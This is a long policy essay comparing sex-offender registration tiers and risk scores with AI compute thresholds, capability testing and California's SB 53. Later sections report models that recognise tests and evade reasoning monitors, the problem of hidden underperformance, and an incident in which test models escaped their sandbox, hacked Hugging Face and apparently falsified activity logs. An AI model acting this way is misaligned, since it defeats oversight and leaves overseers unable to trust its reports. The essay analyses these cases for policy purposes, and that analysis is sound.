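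About 69% of the sample fell into tier III, which means registration for life, while 29% fell into tier II and fewer than 1% into tier I. Since people in tier III reoffended less than those in tier II, and the two tiers made up almost the whole sample, the ten-year rate for tier III must have been below the overall 10.3%. Roughly nine in ten of the people whom the federal scheme would register for life therefore had no new sexual arrest in ten years. Some of them will have committed unreported crimes, but so will some people in tier II.

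The evidence that people in higher tiers reoffended less is weaker than the evidence that the tiers fail to predict reoffending. The inverse relationship was statistically significant only in Florida, the only one of the four states that the federal government had certified as substantially compliant with the Adam Walsh Act. In Minnesota and New Jersey hardly anyone fell outside tier III, so a comparison between tiers could not have shown much. The success of the "state tiers" also needs careful interpretation, because Florida and South Carolina only separated designated predators from everyone else, whereas Minnesota and New Jersey assessed people individually. Too much information was missing in South Carolina to score Static-99R at all, and elsewhere the researchers sometimes used a shorter scale made from the items they had.

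Age mattered as well. Older offenders reoffended less, whether the researchers took age at the offence, at sentencing or at release.

### The Nebraska result

Nebraska once sorted registrants with a 14-factor instrument that included earlier sex charges, mental health diagnoses, and the victim's sex and relationship to the offender. In 2009 its legislature replaced the instrument with the federal tiers, and later asked researchers at the University of Nebraska at Omaha to compare the two. *Nebraska Sex Offender Registry Study* (Spohn, 2013) found that people in tier III were nearly 14 times as likely to reoffend as people in tier I, after allowing for differences between the offenders.

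Spohn judged the federal tiers better than the old instrument for picking out only the highest-risk group, and noted that this sharply contradicted the four-state study. But the tiers consistently failed to separate medium-risk people from low-risk ones. The old instrument separated all three groups, and Spohn preferred it as a general measure of risk.

Reoffending within two years was rare under both systems, at 1.7% among people registered under the old system and 2.6% among those registered under the new one. That difference is poor evidence that the old system prevented crimes, because the two groups registered at different times and the new law also put every registrant on the public website, which had previously listed only the top level.

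### Why the studies may disagree

The samples differ most in tier I, which mainly holds people convicted of misdemeanours. They seldom go to state prison, so the four-state study, which followed released prisoners, included almost none of them. Nebraska's data came from the whole registry, and the 14-fold figure compares tier III with tier I. Both results could be right if the tiers separate misdemeanours from serious felonies but rank the felonies poorly.

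That explains only part of the conflict, because Nebraska's tier III also stood out from tier II. The length of follow-up may explain some of the rest. Spohn followed people for one or two years, and Zgoba and colleagues for five and ten. When a short period yields few new offences, one more can greatly change the ratio between tiers. Suppose 23 of 500 people in tier III reoffend, and one of 300 in tier I. The rates are 4.6% and 0.33%, a ratio of about 14. If one more person in tier I had reoffended, the ratio would be about 7.

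Nebraska's registry also often lacked clear dates for the offence, the prison term and the release, so the researchers sometimes could not tell whether a charge was new or was the one that had led to registration. Many files recorded an arrest but not the court's decision. The four-state study measured rearrest, which counts some people whom a court would acquit and misses anyone the police never caught.

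The studies also differ in who assigned the tiers. The people in the four-state study had left prison before the federal tiers existed, so the tiers could not have affected how closely anyone watched them, whereas Nebraska was using its tiers. Under the federal scheme, the top tier reports to the police most often, which gives officers more chances to discover a new offence.

The four-state study deserves more weight on how well the tiers rank people convicted of serious crimes, because it covered several states and followed people for longer. Spohn also cites New York research by Freeman and Sandler that found the federal tiers ineffective at predicting reoffending. But the tiers may still have some value, since Nebraska's result suggests they may separate the least serious offenders from the rest.

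Spohn found that the best predictors of reoffending in Nebraska were facts about the victims. Reoffending was much more common among people whose registrable offence involved both male and female victims, and also more common where a victim was 11 or under. Officials can read such facts from a case file without judging anyone's character. A legislature that wanted to keep a fixed trigger could therefore probably improve on SORNA's by basing it on facts that predict reoffending instead of on the gravity of the crime.

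### What more compute buys

The case for compute rests on scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model improves as its developer uses more computation, data and parameters. Researchers usually measure the improvement by pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in a text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. In its simplest form the relationship is

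loss = k × C^(−b)

where C is compute and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b is 0.05, using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Each tenfold increase therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. This regularity lets a developer forecast the result of a very expensive run from cheaper ones. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe it as the foundation on which compute thresholds stand.

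In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

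The main one is that loss ignores what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models on an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
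| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss and scored 10 points above GPT-4o. But o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 15.5 points higher, and o3 had almost the same loss and scored 22 points above GPT-4o. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Better pretraining improved these models, but most of the differences in the table had other causes.

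The gains did not all come from reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 also use more computation when they answer. The figures also measure loss, whereas the law counts operations. California's SB 53 avoids the crudest version of the problem by including reinforcement learning in its total. But because it counts all operations equally, the total would still be a poor measure of a model's capability if an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds much more capability than one spent on pretraining.

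Legislators wrote most of these thresholds before the shift to reasoning models was obvious. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that governments were writing frontier AI laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs would produce the next advances, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Later measurements fit his warning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two years before. Progress sped up around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these changes caused the speedup, because companies were also spending more on compute throughout.

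A model trained with 10^26 operations will almost always be more capable than one trained with 10^22, much as offenders in federal tier III may well be riskier than those in a misdemeanour tier. But a frontier law has to draw its line among the leading models, whose compute totals may differ by a factor of three or four, and at that range training methods can easily matter more than the total.

### Computation spent on answers

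Users can make up for less training by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer typically makes up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, they report that using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute on each answer makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

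Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might require only 10^24 when it makes repeated attempts, which could put the model below a training-compute threshold. Neither the EU's AI Act nor President Biden's order has a threshold for computation used in answering. Ansari also points to software that lets a model use tools and remember earlier work, and to methods that compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware. Both can increase what people can do with a model without bringing it closer to a compute threshold.

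How much this matters depends on the danger a legislature has in mind. A company with millions of customers cannot afford to spend 1,000 times as much on every answer, but a criminal who needs one working attack on one hospital might spend that much once. Tests or thresholds that reflect how a model performs for ordinary customers could therefore understate what it can do for the few people who worry the legislature most.

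### Anthropic's disclosure

Laboratories normally keep their training totals secret from competitors, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish discussed Anthropic's totals in posts on X. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he said outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably less.

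McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. He clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If the total left those stages out, the models might still have crossed California's threshold, which counts them.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and that several versions of Opus used less. If any model did exceed that threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, and the law's company-wide duties apply to it regardless of its other models. But SB 53 requires a report only with each new frontier model, so Anthropic could choose whether to publish one for models below the threshold, including some that were among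 the best in the world when they came out.

The same discussion shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compute. Nesov, an informed outsider, had earlier estimated from prices and hardware that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, which probably put them on the wrong side of the legal threshold. After the disclosure he revised his reasoning, including his assumptions about chip efficiency and model size. A regulator with access to billing records could check compute much more accurately, but the public has to rely on what the developer reports.

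McCandlish concluded that compute is a poorer guide to the frontier than people expect, because much recent progress has come from better algorithms. He expects this to continue as AI does more of the research. He still thinks compute is essential to developing AI, but wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

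Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish says the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most competitors, since he believes the company trains more efficiently than they do. He has no access to their totals, so he can't confirm this. Anthropic's disclosure that a safety law misses most of its products also helps it argue for its own bill. But a company has little reason to invent such a claim, and an auditor could easily disprove it.

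He added that relying on a compute threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, outside the rules. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, had made a similar complaint in September about SB 53 and a hack involving OpenAI. Incidents can also escape the law for reasons other than a low compute total. In an order that month, Governor Newsom asked whether companies should have to report losses of control, which suggests that the definition of a reportable incident was too narrow as well.

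### How a fixed line drifts

As training methods improve, a capability takes less compute to reach, and a short formula shows how fast it slips under a fixed threshold. Suppose a capability needs C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year. After t years it needs

C₀ ÷ g^t

operations. The next table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 operations and shows three possible rates.

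| | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| After 2 years | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| After 3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| Time until 10^25 is enough | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |

A yearly tripling of compute efficiency is a reasonable but uncertain middle case. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 make a given amount of compute about three times as valuable, but this is an informal estimate of one batch of improvements and might not repeat. If efficiency does triple each year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would keep the same capability above the threshold for only about two more years.

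A fixed compute threshold can miss a strong model while catching a weaker one, because efficiency improves faster at some laboratories than at others. In 2026, one laboratory might have methods nine times as efficient as those of 2024 and train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, while another has methods only twice as efficient and uses 1.5 × 10^26. Matching the first model with 2024 methods would take 5.4 × 10^26 operations and matching the second would take 3 × 10^26, yet the law would cover only the second because it used more actual compute.

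As training budgets rise, a fixed threshold also covers too many models, because even those well behind the frontier eventually cross it. No single threshold fixes both errors, since raising it would exclude more of these models but miss more of the capable ones that efficient laboratories train, and lowering it would do the reverse.

Drift is less serious if society's defences improve as fast as training does. A model that could break into most hospital networks in 2024 might fail once better software has repaired them. A legislature could then tolerate models reaching the same capability with less compute. Defences are more likely to keep pace in computer security, where defenders can use the same models, than against biological weapons, where new vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to reach people.

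### Pleading down and training below

A defendant who fears registration can offer to plead guilty to an offense that does not require it, such as ordinary assault. The plea spares the prosecutor the risk of losing at trial, and the victim may not have to testify. The defendant is just as dangerous as he would have been if convicted of the original charge, but he never appears on the registry. Defendants have more reason to seek such a deal when the duty is heavier and more automatic, as it was under California's old rule, when a change of charge could spare someone a lifetime of reporting.

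Such bargains also make tiers less accurate for the people who do register. Someone who committed a tier III crime may plead to a tier II one, which would make tier II look riskier than its offences are. This could partly explain why tier II did so badly in the four-state study, although Zgoba and colleagues tried to correct for it by reviewing the most serious offence in each file.

A developer can stay below a compute threshold on its own, unlike a defendant, who needs a prosecutor's consent to plead to an offense that doesn't require registration. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that reduce training compute while preserving much of a model's capability, or even increasing it, and propose a legal fix for each.

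| Technique | What they report | Repair they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | A gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing one model to train another, including distillation | A saving of up to about tenfold | Allow for that saving when calculating the total |
| Enlarging a trained model and continuing its training | A saving of 20% to 76% | Count this training and allow for the saving |
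| Using more computation per answer | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | Take answering compute into account |

Distillation is closest to the plea bargain, because it can leave a nearly equal model with a much smaller total on record. But people usually distil models for an innocent reason, since smaller models are cheaper to run and customers like that. Likewise, a laboratory that finds a more efficient training method will use it whether or not a threshold exists. A law that punished only deliberate avoidance would therefore miss most of the models that end up below the line, and officials would have to prove what a developer intended.

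### Repairing the trigger

In Minnesota, a listed charge can trigger registration even if the defendant pleads to a lesser crime. This rule closes much of this loophole, but it relies on an accusation that no court has upheld, so people whom prosecutors overcharged will sometimes have to register.

Fixes to compute thresholds involve a similar trade-off. Suppose a developer distils a model using 2 × 10^25 operations. If the law multiplied that by ten, the largest saving that Pistillo and Villalobos report, the model would count as 2 × 10^26 and cross California's threshold. If the true saving were only threefold, the model should count as 6 × 10^25 and stay below it. A flat multiplier of ten would therefore catch many distilled models far from the frontier, while estimating the saving case by case would turn a simple calculation into a technical dispute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge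 that the current estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

California's vetoed SB 1047 took a narrower approach to fine-tuning. It covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model if the extra work used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The version in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027 and required developers to calculate the cost from average cloud prices when fine-tuning began. The fine-tuning rule would have covered some companies that build on other developers' models and that SB 53 appears to leave out. It would not have covered a small model trained on a large model's answers, because that is a new model rather than a modified copy.

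Another approach is to count all of a company's computing, so that it gains nothing by splitting or relabelling a training run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for a related purpose, limiting how much compute companies devote to making AI more capable. They want the definition to work even if companies reframe their projects to escape it, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The most robust rule would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it, mainly because companies could then not use their remaining compute on safety research without running into the limit. This objection is weaker for a law that only decides who must publish a safety framework, and a crude total might work quite well there.

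Regulators could also watch how people use models after training. Ansari reviews twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting that use, and finds that cloud companies and AI developers already run the basic technology for fifteen of them commercially. But none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and a user who can fine-tune a downloaded copy can remove the protections built into it. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than counting the operations in a training run does.

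California could change its threshold. The first yearly recommendation on the law's definitions is due less than a month after McCandlish's disclosure, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites comments on those definitions. A new threshold would keep the rule easy to apply, but it would start to go out of date immediately.

Legislators once considered tying a compute threshold to a fixed level of performance, so that the amount of compute would fall as methods improved. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 that also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations on common benchmarks. In the example of the two laboratories, this draft would have covered the efficient one despite its lower total.

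The final bill dropped that wording. A developer would have had to predict its model's test results before training it, and experts could reasonably have disagreed about the prediction. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing the leading models once they all score near the maximum. Kaplan's alternative to a limit on loss has some of the same problems. According to oaoage, he would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, all of which require testing.

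## Whether risk can be assessed reliably enough to carry legal duties

A legislature that stops using convictions or compute to measure danger has to rely on risk assessments, so it needs to know how often they are right. Researchers can answer that fairly well for sex offenders, but much less well for AI models.

### How accurate Static-99R is

Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of a risk score with the area under the curve, or AUC. For sex offenders, this is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended after release had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a score that ranked every reoffender above every non-reoffender would give 1.

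Static-99R has an AUC of about 0.69, according to pooled research cited by Ditchfield, Azizian and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*. This means that if one man reoffends and another does not, the tool ranks the reoffender as higher risk about seven times in ten. Holper, Cerullo and colleagues (2023) combined 13 samples with 27,243 men in *Predictive and incremental validity of the Static-99, Static-99R, and STABLE-2007* and also judged the tool's accuracy moderate.

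An AUC measures how well a score ranks people by risk, not how likely any of them is to reoffend. That likelihood also depends on the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. In *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, Helmus (2021) puts the five-year rate of detected sexual reoffending at about 7% in representative samples. In one Texas study of more than 17,000 men, it was 4%.

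The next table shows why the base rate matters so much, using the example of 1,000 men assessed with an instrument roughly as accurate as Static-99R. The instrument flags 46% of those who will reoffend and 14% of those who will not.

| Base rate | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged men who reoffend | Share of unflagged men who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 of 20 | 137 of 980 | 6% | 1.3% |
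| 7% | 32 of 70 | 130 of 930 | 20% | 4.5% |
| 13% | 60 of 130 | 122 of 870 | 33% | 8.6% |

In every row, most of the men the instrument flags do not reoffend, and more than half of those who do reoffend are not flagged. *The key role of base rates*, by Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar result from published studies. They estimate that where sexual reoffending is rare, only 3% to 13% of men rated high risk reoffend, while almost 99% of men rated low risk do not. The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because at a base rate of 2%, 98% of the whole group would not reoffend.

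Flagged men in the table are still four to five times as likely to reoffend as the others, so a police force with limited time would do well to visit them first. But most flagged men do not reoffend, so a state could not justify a heavy duty by saying that a flagged man probably will.

Helmus finds that risk scales rank people consistently across samples, but the probability attached to each score varies between samples for reasons researchers do not fully understand. In the US, civil commitment, which can confine a person indefinitely, often depends on an absolute probability, such as "more likely than not" in Washington state. Helmus notes the irony that the gravest decision relies on the scales' least reliable output. A state can assign registry levels by rank, so they depend less on the exact probability.

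Nobody knows the true rates of sexual reoffending either, because victims report only a minority of sexual offences. In one model Helmus discusses, a detected rate of 15% could correspond to an actual rate anywhere between 19% and 82%. She doubts the top of that range, partly because the model assumed that men already known to the police are no easier to catch than anyone else.

### When evaluators depart from the score

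An experienced evaluator who knows things the score leaves out might be able to improve on a ranking that is right seven times in ten. In Minnesota, the committees that decide how much the public learns about each registrant receive a score from a local instrument, the MnSOST-3, but can assign a different risk level from the one it implies.

Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque examined 650 sex offenders who left Minnesota prisons in 2012. Committees had overridden the risk score in roughly half the cases, according to a summary in Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*. In the 441 cases that allowed a comparison, the overrides made the predictions significantly worse. Helmus writes that the committees' final risk levels had little or no relationship to later arrests for sex offenses, although the scores alone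 had a strong one.

This was a small test, since police rearrested only 26 of the 650 men for a sex offence within four years. Duwe also works for the state's corrections department and helped to develop the MnSOST-3, so he was judging a rival to his own instrument. But other research supports this finding. Helmus cites a study of more than 24,000 people convicted of other crimes and 1,900 convicted of sexual ones, in which overrides reduced accuracy for both groups, and more so for the sex offenders. In another jurisdiction, managers explained this research to staff and asked them to override no more than about 5% of scores, but the overrides still made the predictions less accurate.

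Helmus suggests several reasons. Evaluators may add weight for a fact that overlaps with what the score already counts. Disgust at the crime may play a part, since evaluators raise scores far more often than they lower them. Their agreement about when to override is also close to chance, and judgements that inconsistent can hardly predict anything. Some early evidence suggests that downward overrides, which are rarer, predict better.

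Judgement does not always make predictions less accurate. Chevalier (2017) pooled 69 samples with 10,871 people and compared total scores with evaluators' summary ratings. The two were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.698 and 0.701 respectively. Judgement seems to reduce accuracy mainly when evaluators start with a validated score and then feel free to depart from it for any reason.

Registries should limit overrides of the risk score to a few stated grounds. Helmus would take exceptional facts into account, such as an announced plan to reoffend, but would report them separately and leave the score unchanged.

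### Who hired the evaluator

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether experts' scores depend on who is paying them. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two instruments in return for some paid work a few weeks later. When 108 of them came back, a lawyer spent about 15 minutes telling each one about the case. He told some that he worked for the prosecution and others the defence. All of them then scored the same offenders from the same files.

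The experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports an average gap of about three points on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has a maximum of 40 points and leaves a good deal to the scorer's interpretation. The researchers also paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, which ordinary scoring error should produce less than 3% of the time.

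On the Static-99, an earlier version of the Static-99R, the gap was in the same direction but smaller. Its scoring rules are much tighter and leave less room for bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert leaned towards the supposed employer. But when the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, participants typically named people unlike themselves, with older experts naming younger ones and public employees naming private practitioners.

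Even with a tight scoring manual, an evaluator who has scored a man must still decide which group's reoffending rate to quote for him. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 experts, which found that those who usually worked for the defence favoured ways of reporting that conveyed the lowest risk.

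AI developers often choose and pay the people who evaluate their models. Anthropic's draft federal bill would allow this as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Murrie's experiment suggests that this safeguard is too weak. His experts received a flat $100 per file whatever score they gave, yet their scores tended to favor the side they believed had hired them. They had no real prospect of repeat business, whatever they imagined, whereas AI evaluators may hope to work for the same few developers for years.

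AI evaluation also lacks a check that trials provide. In court, each side usually has its own expert and a judge can compare them, but nobody hires a second evaluator to argue that a model is dangerous. A regulator could assign evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on developers, which would remove the commercial incentive to favor developers. This would not guarantee neutrality, since the experts who thought they were helping the state also favored its side. Given the gap between the two instruments, a simpler precaution would be to fix the tests and scoring rules before anyone sees the model's results.

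### No base rate for catastrophe

The reoffending records behind Static-99R have no AI counterpart. Laws like SB 53 mostly aim to prevent very rare events, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators therefore cannot check whether models they rated dangerous caused more such events than models they rated safe.

The absence of past disasters is weaker reassurance than it seems. If each of *n* models has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that none of them does is

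(1 − p)^n

Statisticians often treat a level of risk as ruled out if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. By that standard, a record with no catastrophes rules out annual risks per model above roughly 3 divided by the number of model-years observed. If thirty models each ran for a year without a catastrophe, that would rule out only annual risks above about 10% per model. Showing that the risk was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe.

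Even that calculation assumes the models are alike. Each generation can do things the previous one could not, so a safe record for last year's models is weak evidence of how safe this year's will be. A man's risk of reoffending also changes, but mostly in ways researchers have measured, such as the decline with age.

Experts could fill the gap with judgement. Helmus cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert opinion can beat a formula only when experts have a predictable environment, plenty of practice, and prompt feedback on mistakes. Estimates of AI catastrophe meet none of these conditions well. Capability tests meet them better, because an evaluator who predicts that a model cannot solve a problem can check that prediction the same day.

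### What tests showed about GPT-6 Astra

The strongest evidence for AI assessment in 2026 comes from tests of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can attack well-defended real-world systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

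Irregular, an outside evaluator, also found a large jump in ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on sets of security problems. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on problems graded easy and from 17% to 39% on those graded hard. Neither model solved any problem in the top difficulty grade.

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported another result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to attack. Both Astra models took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

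The agreement between these assessors is reassuring. A company rated its own product at the top level even though it had reason to play down the danger, and a government laboratory that did not sell the model came to the same view. The results also fit earlier ones. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, finishing it in three of ten attempts.

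But the tests measured ability under conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI notes that its ranges have lacked the active defenders and defensive tools that protect a well-run company. In the December test, the models ran without safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A regulator can conclude that the Astra models are much better attackers than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how many successful attacks their release will cause. Static-99R has a similar limitation, since it ranks people more reliably than it predicts what any of them will do.

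Outsiders also have trouble checking results that only the developer has produced. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card (the developer's technical report) for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about an internal test of how often the model made things up. They said it omitted even the number of questions. By contrast, any trained scorer can use Static-99R's manual to repeat an assessment from the same file.

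### Models that recognise a test

Static-99R relies mostly on a man's age and criminal record, which he cannot improve by behaving well during an assessment. Many AI tests instead depend on how a model behaves during the test, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. OpenAI later found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's November 2026 review. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

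When a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although the signs do not prove that this awareness improved its behaviour. OpenAI accepted much of this point when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

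A model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave unusually well, but it cannot break into a network if it lacks the skill. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. Test awareness gives little reason to doubt the December result, but good reason to doubt a finding that a model is too weak or too well-behaved to be dangerous.

That asymmetry makes assessments better suited to adding legal duties than to removing them, at least until evaluators can show that a model is not performing below its ability in tests.

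### A dispute over what a rating requires

Even when everyone accepts a risk rating, they may disagree about the duties that follow. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards its own framework required at that level. These were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a breach could lead to millions of dollars in fines.

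Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

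OpenAI acknowledged, however, that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore could not show that the model lacked such autonomy, especially since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for working independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode saw no ambiguity in the framework. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public record does not settle who was right about the law.

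Both sides accepted the "high" rating but disagreed about whether a second finding was necessary, and about whom the uncertainty should count against when the tests for that finding were poor. OpenAI had written the rules and run the tests, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4, and in this case it also interpreted the disputed wording. If AI ratings are to carry legal duties, a legislature or regulator needs to specify the duties attached to each rating before a developer has a model it wants to release.

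### The Hugging Face incident and California's reporting rule

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. The incident became an early test of SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

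- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

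The first three categories require actual harm. If thieves stole the most capable model in the world, its developer would have nothing to report under the first category until somebody got hurt. The fourth category instead requires a finding about risk.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The incident did real harm, but it caused no known injury and nothing near $1 billion in damage, so it falls outside the first three categories.

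The fourth is harder to dismiss. Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law and AI, examine its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They think the models may have deceived OpenAI, though the facts public in July did not settle this. Mission Local reports that a later outside review found agents had falsified some records of their activity, which makes deception more plausible. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Better hacking ability increases the damage a model could do, but so do most improvements, and this incident was far from mass injury.

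Commentators also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the incident as excluded because it began during a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena argue that the exception does not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and its designers had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their narrower reading fits the wording better, since the exception covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". If it covered every evaluation, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened before release.

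This failure is separate from the one Anthropic's Sam McCandlish claimed in December, that the compute threshold kept the incident out. The state agency's explanation concerned the type of incident, not the size of the models. If the models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, they would not have been frontier models, and the incident would have fallen outside the categories for a second reason. But lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made it reportable, because the harm and risk conditions would have stayed the same. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, although that bill also applied only to very large and expensive models.

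### Reports that presuppose the answer

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that SB 53 requires a judgment about risk before the report that would inform it. The state collects incident reports to learn how dangerous frontier models are, but under the fourth category, the duty to report an incident arises only once somebody has established that it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Often nobody can tell without details that the report would supply, such as how hard the models' environment was to escape and how long the company took to notice.

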